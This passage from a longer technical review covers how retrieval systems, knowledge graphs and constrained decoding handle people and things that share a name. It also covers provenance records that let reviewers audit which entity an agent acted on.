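Favouring the most famous bearer of a name is sensible when the query contains no clue about which one is meant. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), which describes a system for finding people by location, argues that a search for just "Alexandria" should bring up the dominant place first. The trombone question did contain a clue, but BLINK's ranking didn't reflect it.

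### Sentences cut off from their subject

*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which one passage describes Daniel Day-Lewis, another describes Tom Hanks, and each contains a sentence that begins "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor". Many systems retrieve single sentences instead of whole passages because sentences match a question more precisely. If a system retrieves only these two sentences, a model asked when Day-Lewis won can't tell which one is about him.

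The DER-RAG system has a language model identify the main subject of each passage in advance. It then puts that name in front of every retrieved sentence just before the answering model reads it, as in "Daniel Day-Lewis: He won…". The search still uses the original sentences. For questions that take several steps, DER-RAG also writes the answer to one step into the next question by name, so that the search query contains the name instead of a pronoun such as "him".

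To test the prefix separately from the search, Lee and Lim skipped the search and gave GPT-4o-mini the same passages for each question in three formats. The passages always included the evidence for the answer. The scores are F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Format of the evidence | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 49.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
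| Separate sentences | 46.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Separate sentences with the subject's name | 47.9 | 64.6 | 65.2 |

Splitting the passages lowered scores by two to three points on each set of questions, and the names restored most or all of those points. With 200 questions per set, differences this small could be partly due to chance, although they were in the same direction on all three sets. The share of exactly correct answers rose on two sets but fell on MuSiQue from 36.0% to 35.5%, a difference of one question.

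The prefix helped more when a search had chosen the sentences. Adding it to the same retrieved sentences raised the share of exact answers by about nine points on MuSiQue and 2Wiki and five on HotpotQA. A likely reason is that a search returns only some of a passage's sentences. In the test without a search, the model had all of them and could sometimes work out who "he" was.

DER-RAG assigns one subject to each passage, so a sentence about a co-star in the Day-Lewis passage would carry Day-Lewis's name. None of the three sets tests namesakes, which a bare name can't tell apart. The prefix in "Michael Jordan: He was born in…" doesn't help if sentences about both Jordans start with it. It would have to be something like "Michael Jordan (basketball player)" or a database identifier, which brings back the problem of linking each name to the right entity.

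### Answers from pages about several namesakes

Two studies from 2024 examined how models of that time handled documents about several entities with the same name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 2.9 correct answers each. One question is which state Judge Day was born in. The documents describe Charles Bernard Day, born in Alabama; Edward William Day, born in Rhode Island; and William Louis Day, born in Ohio.

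The question doesn't specify which judge the user means, so the best reply names all three. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave each type of answer when it received only relevant documents, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of answer | What it would look like for Judge Day | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Names all three judges with their states | 38.9% | 58.6% |
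| Partial | Names one or two judges with their states | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| No answer | Replies that the documents don't say | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Without examples, each of the five models merged entities in 19% to 23% of its answers. These rates may be slightly too high, because the sorting software also counted an answer as merged if it named one judge properly and gave another judge's state without naming that judge.

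The models could read single documents well enough. GPT-4's replies contained 86% of the words in the correct answer when it received one document, compared with 63% when it received several. Some of this drop occurred because a reply to several documents has to include more answers, not because of confusion. Adding other search results to the relevant documents lowered the figure to 51%. When all the documents came from the search, it fell to 41%, probably in large part because the top five passages included only 1.2 of the relevant documents on average.

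*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) tested whether models mix up people who share a name when writing biographies from search results. Its dataset, AmbigBio, has 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, which belong to an average of 4.6 entities each. For each name, five models received the top five search results and instructions to write a biography with citations. Those results covered about 2.2 people with the name. Most of the models mixed facts about different people, even though the titles of the results often told them apart, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

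Fame mattered less here than in the search. When the passages covered several people and a model wrote about only one, it chose the most-viewed person 45% to 55% of the time, close to the rate expected from choosing at random between two or three people.

A model that notices a name is ambiguous may still give a poor answer. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reprints a model's reply about the birthplace of Paul Walker. The search had found one man born in Shrewsbury in 1966 and another born in Georgia in 1935. The model listed Shrewsbury, Kilwinning and North Ayrshire as the most reliable answers, then added that there might be several people called Paul Walker.

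### True sentences in a false paragraph

Llama 2 13B combined two men named Dick Hanley in one of Chiang and Lee's biographies. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other was known for American football and died on December 16, 1970.

| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true of the swimmer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was a swimmer. | Dick Hanley (Swimmer) | Yes | Yes |
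| He was born in 1936. | Dick Hanley (Swimmer) | Yes | Yes |
| He died on December 16, 1970. | Dick Hanley (American Football) | Yes | No |

A reader would conclude that Dick Hanley was a swimmer who died in his thirties in 1970, which is true of neither man with that name. Yet every sentence is true of one of them, and the page it cites supports it.

FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single facts and computes the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It gives this paragraph 3/3, or 100%. Chiang and Lee changed the procedure to catch the error, and called the result D-FActScore:

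1. Split the text into single facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, find the one entity that best matches its facts.
4. Check every fact in the group against that entity's page only.

D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's entity ÷ all facts

The three Hanley sentences form one group, and the swimmer matches it best. His page supports two of the three facts, so the score is 67%. If the last sentence had read "Another Dick Hanley, known for American football, died on December 16, 1970", the sentences would form two groups and the score would be 100%.

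Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns compare how many people a biography appears to describe with how many people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

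Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It copied the passages more closely, which kept its individual facts accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4, so it missed much of the mixing of facts about different people. Across all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 0.4 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter one.

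D-FActScore detects conflation, but it misses a consistent answer about the wrong person. If a user wants the swimmer and gets an accurate biography of the football figure, the score is 100% because all the facts fit one entity.

Sentence-by-sentence citation checks have the same weakness as FActScore. Checking that each cited page is about the right name would have caught the phone-call claim in the Munich case, but it doesn't help here because both pages are about someone named Dick Hanley. The software would have to check that all the sentences about "him" cite pages about the same person.

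Checking documents for contradictions would catch some cases. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a measure that flags claims that one document supports and another contradicts, and its test data include AmbigDocs questions. The measure could flag the date of death if the swimmer's page gave a different one. But pages about a swimmer and a man who worked in football don't contradict each other just because the two people had different careers.

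### Namesakes mixed with false documents

Real search results also contain errors, and an error about one person can look like a correct fact about someone else with the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which documents put Michael Jordan's birth in 1963, 1956 and 1998. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the Berkeley professor in 1956, but 1998 is false. A system that keeps only the most common answer will leave out the professor, while keeping every answer will repeat the error.

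The RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents per question. About 1.7 of those documents are irrelevant or false. The false ones are real documents in which the correct answer was replaced with a plausible wrong one.

Their remedy, MADAM-RAG, is a debate between copies of one model:

1. Each copy reads a single document and answers from it alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined one with reasons.
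3. The first copies read the combined answer and may revise their own. This repeats for up to three rounds, or until no answer changes.

The professor's document therefore gets its own answer even if three other documents are about the player. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained every correct answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

| Model | RAMDocs, all documents in one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, debate |
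|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 26.4 | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 63.0 |

The debate helped every time, but on RAMDocs it gained only two to six points. It also requires more computation. With an average of 5.5 documents and three rounds, one question can take about 20 model calls instead of one.

Two further tests with Llama 3.3 fit the idea that models follow the majority. When one correct answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, accuracy fell by up to 8% with all documents in one prompt but stayed roughly level with the debate. Adding up to three false documents lowered the one-prompt accuracy by 46% and also lowered the debate's accuracy, which remained higher.

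RAMDocs scoring doesn't check which entity each answer belongs to, so a system could score well and still confuse its readers. "Michael Jordan was born in 1956 and 1963" would pass, although Lee, Ye and Choi would call it merged. This is one reason not to compare the AmbigDocs columns above with GPT-4's 38.9% complete answers.

An approach that takes less compute is to have a model rate each document's relevance and pass on only the highest-rated ones. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. On RAMDocs, the models scored between 14.0% and 21.6% without the ratings and between 14.2% and 22.8% with them, an average gain of about one point. Repeating the ratings or adding assessors with other roles did not reliably improve results.

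The gain is small partly because the models had room for five documents, and more than half of the dataset's questions come with five or fewer, so all of them fit. Relevance is also the wrong criterion for separating namesakes. Pages about either Jordan are relevant to the question of when Michael Jordan was born, and so is the page with the false year.

### Evidence on current models

The models in these trials are all well behind the late-2026 frontier, and no one seems to have published AmbigBio or AmbigDocs results for models near it. The rates above are therefore best read as describing how older models failed.

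*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs with more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the task was to remove conflicting snippets rather than answer the questions. Asking a model directly which snippets conflict tended to discard useful evidence, and locating the conflicts step by step preserved more of it. The paper defines a conflict as snippets that give incompatible answers to the same question. Under that definition, accurate pages about two Jordans could conflict, and removing one would hide the ambiguity.

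The best evidence that newer models merge different people less often comes from Chen and Zhang's historical records, where GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never confused two people once they had descriptions of both. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents without namesakes, suggests where the remaining errors come from. The strong models were less accurate with search than when given exactly the right pages, but only when the search had missed at least one of those pages. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate even when the search had found them all. Together, these results make it likely that search failures now cause a larger share of naming errors than merging does, though nobody has tested this on shared names.

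A recent model can still accept the wrong person from a search result. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi-K2.6 had to identify someone from three biographical clues. The model followed a lead from a crossword-solving website, concluded that the results clearly pointed to Peter Biar Ajak, and answered with that name. The correct surname was Chikwe. This is only one case, but the model settled on a candidate even though it had tools for checking the other clues.

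### Missing knowledge and the choice of a candidate

Retrieval works well for supplying facts that a model doesn't have. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AmbigDocs, the three models gave all the correct answers 1% to 4% of the time from memory and 41% to 54% of the time with the documents. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval, because models answering from memory tend to give one answer when the test requires several.

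Retrieval grounding does much less to settle which entity the user meant. If the question contains a clue, as the trombone question did, a better search can use it. If the question is just "Where was Judge Day born?", the passages can only show that several judges have that name. That helps if the system then lists them or asks which one the user meant. Babu and Indukuri's agents had to act instead, and their wrong-entity rate was still 26.0% when they had a list of candidates.

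Retrieval could make some errors more likely. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer about Michael Batkin because the name was unfamiliar. If a search had returned a page about a different Michael Batkin, the model would have had facts to report, a source to cite and less reason to decline, but it still would not have known which Michael Batkin the user meant. No trial seems to have measured how often this happens.

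One way to avoid the problem is to choose the entity before retrieving anything about it. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles an expert's public writing into instructions for an agent, first checks whether the expert's name is ambiguous, using only one web search and one model call. If it is, the user picks a person. If no user is present, the run stops and prints the option for specifying the person. This prevents the system from combining two people with the same name, such as an economist and a basketball coach in the paper's example.

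The check fails if that first search returns only results about the famous person with the name, because the name will then look unambiguous, as Sophia Silva's did with the first-match lookup. Searching a database that lists every entity with the name would be safer, provided the person is in it.

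## Trials of knowledge-graph constraints

A database that lists each Michael Jordan separately can do more than supply text for a model to read. Software can also use it to block any output that refers to nothing in the database. Developers combine knowledge graphs with language models in three main ways:

- Software finds relevant triples, writes them out as text and adds them to the prompt. The model can still ignore or misread them.
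- The model translates the question into a database query, and the database returns the answer.
- Software restricts what the model can write to names, identifiers or chains of facts that exist in the graph.

Constraining the output is the strictest method, but trials of database queries show most clearly how often a valid identifier is also the correct one.

### Valid identifiers in database queries

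Wikidata gives every entity and relation a code. A query for the film Sergei Eisenstein edited needs Q8003 for Eisenstein and P1040 for "film editor". The digits carry no meaning, so a model without a list of codes has to remember them.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) compared three ways for GPT-4o to write SPARQL queries. In the first, the model wrote the codes from memory. In the second, a search added likely codes to the prompt. In the third, the paper's own method, the model wrote a name and a short description in place of each code, and software then filled in the codes from a list. The table gives percentages of queries for two sets of questions.

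| Method | LC-QuAD 2.0: code not on the list | LC-QuAD 2.0: right set of entities | QALD-10: code not on the list | QALD-10: right set of entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 81.0 | 7.0 | 83.8 | 11.9 |
| Search, then write | 4.9 | 82.3 | 11.4 | 74.6 |
| Write names, then fill in codes | 0.01 | 79.1 | 0 | 65.5 |

Filling in the codes afterwards almost eliminated unlisted codes, but searching first produced the right entities more often on both datasets. The new method still produced more queries that were entirely correct on LC-QuAD 2.0 (51% against 27%), which is possible because a query with the right entities can still have the wrong relation or structure. Some entity errors don't involve a namesake, because a query that leaves out an entity also counts as wrong. Training helped a lot, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the new method chose the right entities in 94% of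 LC-QuAD 2.0 queries.

When several entries share the name the model wrote, the software picks the one closest in meaning to the name and description together. The model also writes the description, so if it wrongly describes "Michael Jordan" as the basketball player, the software will return a valid code for the basketball player.

Sharma and colleagues also made the list of entities up to nine times longer, and the share of correct queries fell by only about 4%. However, the added entities were irrelevant ones from Wikidata, and adding namesakes would be a harder test.

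Two other papers describe models using codes that exist but are wrong for the query. *MEBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4's draft queries often contained the wrong Wikidata code for ambiguous names such as "Java", which is both a programming language and an island. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), a model asked to query an imaginary graph used the entity's real Wikidata code instead of the code given in the prompt. Checking that the code exists in the imaginary graph would catch this error only if that graph and Wikidata never use the same code for different things.

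### Restricting the output one token at a time

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid name in the first place. The software stores the permitted outputs in a prefix tree, where outputs that begin the same way share a branch. Suppose a directory contains only Alex Chen, Alex Kumar and Priya Shah, and each word is one token:

- Alex
  - Chen
  - Kumar
- Priya
  - Shah

For a request to email Alex, the process might go as follows, with invented probabilities:

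1. The tree permits "Alex" or "Priya" as the first token, and the model writes "Alex".
2. For the next token, the model gives "Smith" a probability of 0.50, "Kumar" 0.30, "Chen" 0.15 and everything else 0.05.
3. The tree permits only "Kumar" and "Chen" after "Alex", so the software sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales these two. "Kumar" gets 0.30/0.45, or 67%, and "Chen" gets 33%.
4. If the model writes "Kumar", it has reached the end of a branch and stops.

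In general, with C(*t*) equal to 1 if the tree permits token *t* and 0 if it doesn't,

new probability of *t* = P(*t*) × C(*t*) ÷ the sum of P × C over all tokens

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) introduced GENRE, which used such a tree to link mentions to about 6 million Wikipedia titles. At each step, the model keeps the few most promising partial titles instead of scoring every title, so the compute it needs depends on how many it keeps and how long the titles are.

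Wikipedia titles suit this method because each belongs to only one page. If a directory contains two people called Alex Chen, a tree of names has one branch for both. The developer would have to add something unique to each name, such as a team or an employee number. A number alone would let the software distinguish them but give the model no information about which person it refers to.

### Restricting chains of facts

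The same technique can restrict a whole line of reasoning. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, built a system that works in five steps:

1. Software links the names in the question to entries in the graph.
2. It collects every path of up to two relations that starts from those entries.
3. It writes the paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree.
4. A small model, trained for this task, writes ten paths that the tree permits, each followed by a suggested answer.
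5. A general model reads the ten paths and suggestions and writes the final answer.

The constraint applies only to the paths. The models write the suggested and final answers freely.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase, an older public graph. With ChatGPT as the general model, the reply contained at least one correct answer for 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. With ChatGPT alone, the figures were 59.3% and 34.7%.

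They report "zero hallucination", meaning that every path exists in the graph, which the constraint guarantees. Removing the constraint lowered accuracy on WebQSP but hardly changed it on CWQ. Without the constraint, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that exists in the graph. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. On CWQ, the constraint therefore improved the stated reasons much more than the answers.

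### How much the constraint adds

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples from both question sets by hand and judged only 52% of WebQSP's answers and 49% of CWQ's correct. For example, the answer key gives a year, 2005, for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" A score above 90% on either set therefore partly measures agreement with wrong answers.

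The researchers then built a new set of questions from Wikidata, and 96% of the 300 checked by hand were correct. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 1,079 test questions under five conditions. A smaller model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

| What GPT-4o had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 54.2% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 59.0% |
| Think-on-Graph (ToG), which explores the graph step by step | 59.9% |
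| Plan-on-Graph (PoG), which also revises its plan | 60.2% |
| The facts needed for the answer, supplied as text | 84.9% |

The constrained system scored about five points higher than the model given only the question, a gain no larger than that of the two systems that explored the graph without such a constraint. Supplying the right facts as text raised the score by about 31 points. That gain assumes a perfect search, which no real system has, but it suggests that finding the right part of the graph matters far more than preventing invalid paths. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably answer more of the questions from memory.

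### Excluding an invented Alex

A developer can apply the same restriction to a tool call by requiring each argument to be an existing identifier of the right type. Suppose the user means Alex Chen, but the company directory also lists a meeting room called Alex. An email tool that accepts only people in the directory would reject the room.

| Recipient the model might choose | In the directory? | A person? | Permitted? |
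|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Smith, whom the model invented | No | – | No |
| The Alex meeting room | Yes | No | No |
| Alex Kumar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alex Chen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The constraint excludes the invented person and the meeting room, but it allows both Kumar and Chen. It would also let Babu and Indukuri's agents reschedule the "launch sync" meeting instead of the launch event if both counted as calendar events.

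Narrower types exclude more candidates. Pons and colleagues give the example of a "Justin" in a text about the MTV awards. Limiting the candidates to musicians removes Justin Trudeau, but it can't separate two musicians called Justin. In an office, limiting them to members of the launch team might leave only one Alex, if the directory lists current team members.

A constraint can also make an error harder to notice. In the prefix-tree example, the unconstrained model would most likely have written "Alex Smith", and the email tool would have returned an error because no such person exists. With the constraint, the model most likely writes to Alex Kumar, and the tool reports success. When the model gets the name badly wrong, an error message is more useful than an email to the nearest valid recipient.

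One remedy is to include "ask the user" among the permitted outputs. Without it, the model has to pick someone even if the right Alex isn't in the directory. Sharma and colleagues tested a related safeguard by deleting some entities from the list and having the system refuse whenever its best match fell below a similarity threshold. A higher threshold caught more of the unanswerable questions but produced correct queries for fewer of the answerable ones, and about 0.85 gave the best balance. Unlike Babu and Indukuri's gate, this safeguard doesn't require the best match to beat the second-best by a minimum margin, so it could still accept Kumar when Chen scores almost as high.

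### When a language model builds the graph

All of this assumes that each entry in the graph stands for one entity. Language models now build some graphs, and they can merge two entities with the same name into one entry or split one entity across two entries.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes GPTKB 2.0, a graph of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Its builders started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and asked GPT-5.1 for facts about each new entity. Whenever a fact mentioned a name, they gave a smaller model the five existing entries with the most similar names, and it decided whether the name referred to one of them. The builders checked 100 matches and 100 non-matches by hand.

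| Decision | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Merged a mention into an entry with the same name | 98 |
| Merged a mention into an entry with a different name | 91 |
| Kept two entries with the same name apart | 100 |
| Gave an entity only one entry | 95 |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because the check looked for duplicates only among the 20 entries with the most similar names. More than 300 entries are called "Faculty of Law", one for each university, so a list of five candidates often omits the right one. The pipeline therefore runs a second check, comparing descriptions among entries with exactly the same name. In a version without this check, 5 of 100 new entities were placed in another entity's entry, and duplicates remained in 22 of 100 merges.

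*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turned this method into a web tool that builds a graph on any topic with any suitable model. Most of the test graphs used smaller open models, and the results were less accurate. One of the researchers checked 61 merges blind and judged 78% of them correct (95% confidence interval: 66% to 89%). Most of the wrong merges combined related things, such as "Sonnengott" (German for "sun god") and the Babylonian god Shamash.

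The tool has a slider that controls how cautiously the model merges names into existing entries. The cautious setting allows a merge only if the name and the entry are at least 90% similar, for example. This setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, although the samples were small enough for chance to explain some of the difference. It also increased the graph about Babylon from 662 entries to 1,104. Giordano and colleagues attribute the increase to duplicates, though some of the extra entries may be real entities that the standard run never reached.

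The slider does little to keep namesakes separate, because the tool always offers identically named entries as merge candidates, whatever the setting. Cautious merging reduces errors like the one about Shamash, but whether two people called Alex Chen stay separate still depends on the model's judgement. All five pairs of identically named entries in the sample were correctly kept separate, which is encouraging, but five pairs are too few to establish an error rate.

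Evaluations of systems that build graphs from documents often don't measure false merges. *RAKG* (Zhang, Si and colleagues, 2025) merges entries that pass both a similarity threshold and a model's check, and reports 95.91% accuracy. That figure is the share of facts from the source articles that a model could recover from the graph. A graph that combined both Michael Jordans into one entry could still score 100%, because it would contain every fact about each of them.

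Wang, Zhou and Fang (2025), in *BookRAG*, rank the existing entries by similarity to a new entity and look for a sharp drop in the scores. If one entry scores far above the rest, the software merges the new entity into it without calling a model. They designed this to unite different names for one thing, such as "LLM" and "Large Language Model". But when a second person named Alex Chen appears in the documents, the existing Alex Chen could easily score far above the rest, and the software would then merge two different people.

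### How one false merge spreads

GPTKB 2.0 contains the claim that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. The claim refers to his mother, who died in 1550, but the pipeline linked it to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622.

Suppose someone asks whom the Eleonora Gonzaga who influenced Guidobaldo married. The mother's husband was Francesco Maria I della Rovere. If the graph also records the empress's marriage, it contains this path:

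Guidobaldo II → influenced by → Eleonora Gonzaga → spouse → Ferdinand II

Constrained decoding would permit this path, and Luo and colleagues' measure would count it as existing in the graph. Each link matches a stored triple, but the two triples are about different women. Any other question whose path includes this link could produce the same error.

The error can also affect how the graph grows. The pipeline asks the model for facts about the woman in the entry's description, so this mention leads to more facts about the empress and none about the duke's mother. When the pipeline merges two different names, it stores the new one as an alias, which makes later mentions of that name more likely to be linked to the same entry. Once the same relation and name have led to one entry more than 50 times without exception, the pipeline links them to it automatically without checking. This shortcut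 would repeat a consistent mistake indefinitely, although all 100 automatic links that the builders checked were correct.

Even a low error rate affects many facts in a graph this large. By the time the pipeline had explored 500,000 entities, it had merged about 5.8 million mentions into existing entries. If 1% of those merges were wrong, about 58,000 facts would point to the wrong entity. Such errors can also spread outside the graph, because the web interface described in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) lets people link names in their own texts to the graph's entries.

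For an agent, a false merge usually does more harm than a duplicate. If the directory lists Alex Chen twice, the agent might ask an unnecessary question or miss half of Chen's history. If the directory merges Alex Chen with Alex Kumar, a search returns a single Alex with two email addresses, and the agent has no reason to ask which person the user means.

### When a constraint guarantees the right answer

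If a query accurately expresses what the user wants to know, a knowledge graph will return the right answer under three conditions. Each name in the query must lead to the right entry. The graph must contain every relevant fact, and those facts must be true and current. Each entry must stand for a single entity that has no other entry.

Searching a knowledge graph more carefully doesn't help if the search starts from the wrong entity. For example, a WebQSP question asks what George Wilson does for a living, but the name fits a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* and several athletes. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) trains a model to detect a dead end and go back along its path, but only as far as the starting entity.

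Missing facts cause errors even when a system starts from the right entity. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, Luo and colleagues' system answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph didn't link the character to an actor. *MissDiag* (2026) removed different parts of graphs and found that removing facts next to the answer lowered accuracy most consistently across several kinds of system. In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as the graph lost more of the paths that supported the answers.

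The longer a path is, the more likely it is to include an untrue fact. In the hand check of GPTKB 2.0, 94.5% of 200 sampled triples were true. If errors are independent, both facts in a two-step path are true about 89% of the time.

A model restricted to valid paths can still choose the wrong one. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, Luo and colleagues' system followed a valid path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland, but the right answer was South Brisbane. *Mindful-RAG* (2024) attributes most failures of an earlier graph-based system on WebQSP to the model's reasoning, including its choice of relations. A constraint can prevent some of these mistakes. *Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2025) gives the example of Ray Barone, a television character. The graph around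 him has a relation for television roles but none for film roles, so the constraint excludes the film relation.

A constraint in a tool call can identify the target without further evidence only if it leaves one candidate and the person or thing the user meant is in the database.

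## Does grounding make an agent's actions easier to audit?

An email tool that accepts only valid addresses can still send a message to the wrong Alex, and its log will then show a valid address and a successful call. Someone reviewing the action later needs to know more than that. An action is auditable, in the sense that matters for mistaken identity, if a reviewer can answer four questions from the record alone:

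1. Which entity did the agent act on?
2. Which words in the request did it match to that entity?
3. Which other candidates existed at the time?
4. What evidence decided between them?

A reviewer has to be able to audit the action from the record alone, because databases change. If the second Alex leaves the company a week later, a reviewer who repeats the search will find one candidate and may conclude that the request was never ambiguous.

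### Three logs of the same request

Suppose two customers of an online shop are both named Alex Chen and have the same zip code. One has account C-117. The other, who has account C-204 and lives at 12 Elm Street, asks an agent to cancel their latest order. The invented logs below follow three of the lookup designs that Zhao and colleagues tested. The comparison is based on reasoning about those designs, and no experiment has measured how reviewers respond to such logs.

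With a first-match lookup, the log might read:

```
find_customer(name="Alex Chen", zip="60614")  →  C-117
latest_order(C-117)  →  8812
cancel_order(8812)  →  success
```

With a full-list lookup:

```
find_customer(name="Alex Chen", zip="60614")  →  C-117, C-204
get_customer(C-117)  →  7 Park Avenue, latest order 8812
get_customer(C-204)  →  12 Elm Street, latest order 9034
cancel_order(9034)  →  success
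```

With a street check:

```
find_customer(name="Alex Chen", zip="60614")  →  error: 2 customers match, street required
ask_user(field="street")  →  12 Elm Street
find_customer(name="Alex Chen", zip="60614", street="12 Elm Street")  →  C-204
latest_order(C-204)  →  9034
cancel_order(9034)  →  success
```

| Question | First match | Full list | Street check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entity? | C-117 | C-204 | C-204 |
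| Which words? | Name and zip code | Name and zip code | Name, zip code and street |
| Which other candidates? | None shown | C-117 | One, not identified |
| What decided? | Not shown | Not shown | The street the user gave |

Only the first log records a mistake, but it looks the cleanest. The search returned one customer, the agent found that customer's order, and the cancellation succeeded. The log would contain the same three lines if the owner of C-117 had made the request, so a reviewer can catch the wrong cancellations only by also flagging the right ones. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about agents, and it applies equally to anyone who checks an agent's work from the same evidence. The reviewer can do better only if something else in the record conflicts with the agent's choice of customer, for example if the user mentioned order 9034 and C-117 has no such order.

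The full-list log shows that the agent had a choice but not how it made it. The user may have mentioned Elm Street earlier, or the agent may have guessed. The reviewer still knows to look for evidence of which happened.

A developer who can't change what the agent sees could at least have the database write the number of matches to the log. An auditor who read "2 matches, 1 returned" would then have reason to suspect a problem in a log that otherwise looks clean.

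### What a provenance record contains

Babu and Indukuri write the provenance record for a chosen entity as

π(*m*, *e*) = *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ

where *m* is the mention, *e* is the chosen entity, and each *z* is a piece of evidence for the match, such as an email address, a document's owner or a recent meeting. This formula covers only the chosen entity. In their discussion they ask for more, including the candidates that the search returned and the reason for selecting or rejecting each.

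The longer version is much more useful. "Alex Chen is on the launch team" sounds like a good reason to email Chen about the launch, until the reviewer learns that Alex Kumar is on the team as well. Evidence that fits both candidates can't decide between them, and a record that describes only the winner hides this. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mention | "Alex" in "email Alex about the launch" |
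| Search | Company directory, 14:05, 2 matches, list complete |
| Chosen | P-31 (Alex Chen) |
| Rejected | P-58 (Alex Kumar) |
| Deciding evidence | P-31 is invited to the launch meeting, P-58 is not |
| Source of the evidence | Calendar event E-902, version 4 |

The words "list complete" matter because two matches from a search that stops at two would leave the third question open.

Each fact an agent relies on must also belong to the right entity. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in a benchmark of 656 cases. Its software keeps a ledger that links every fact the agent reads to its source and to the entity it describes. If an agent reads that charge C1 was $49.99, this doesn't count as evidence of the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. An agent that refunds C2 on that basis fails the test, even though the refund is correct.

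Agents often fell short of this standard. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to say whether to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence and then take exactly one action, it met all the requirements in 60.3% of cases. Across the models, agents usually failed by acting too early or stopping the investigation too soon. An agent can reach the right target without establishing that it is right, so some of these failures would appear as successes in a log of outcomes.

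### How a provenance standard represents the choice

PROV, a general standard for provenance from the web standards body W3C, has three basic classes: entities, which are pieces of data such as files or values; activities, which use and produce data; and agents, the people or programs responsible. (In the rest of this discussion, an entity can also be a person.) *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It adds classes for the AI agent, each tool execution, each model call, the prompt and the response, and links them with PROV's relations, such as "used" and "was generated by".

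In one example, a language model helps choose the settings for each layer printed by a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If a layer comes out badly, an engineer can trace the decision back through the model's response and prompt to the sensor data, then forward to the later layers that depended on it. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the demonstration used a workflow that imitates the real one.

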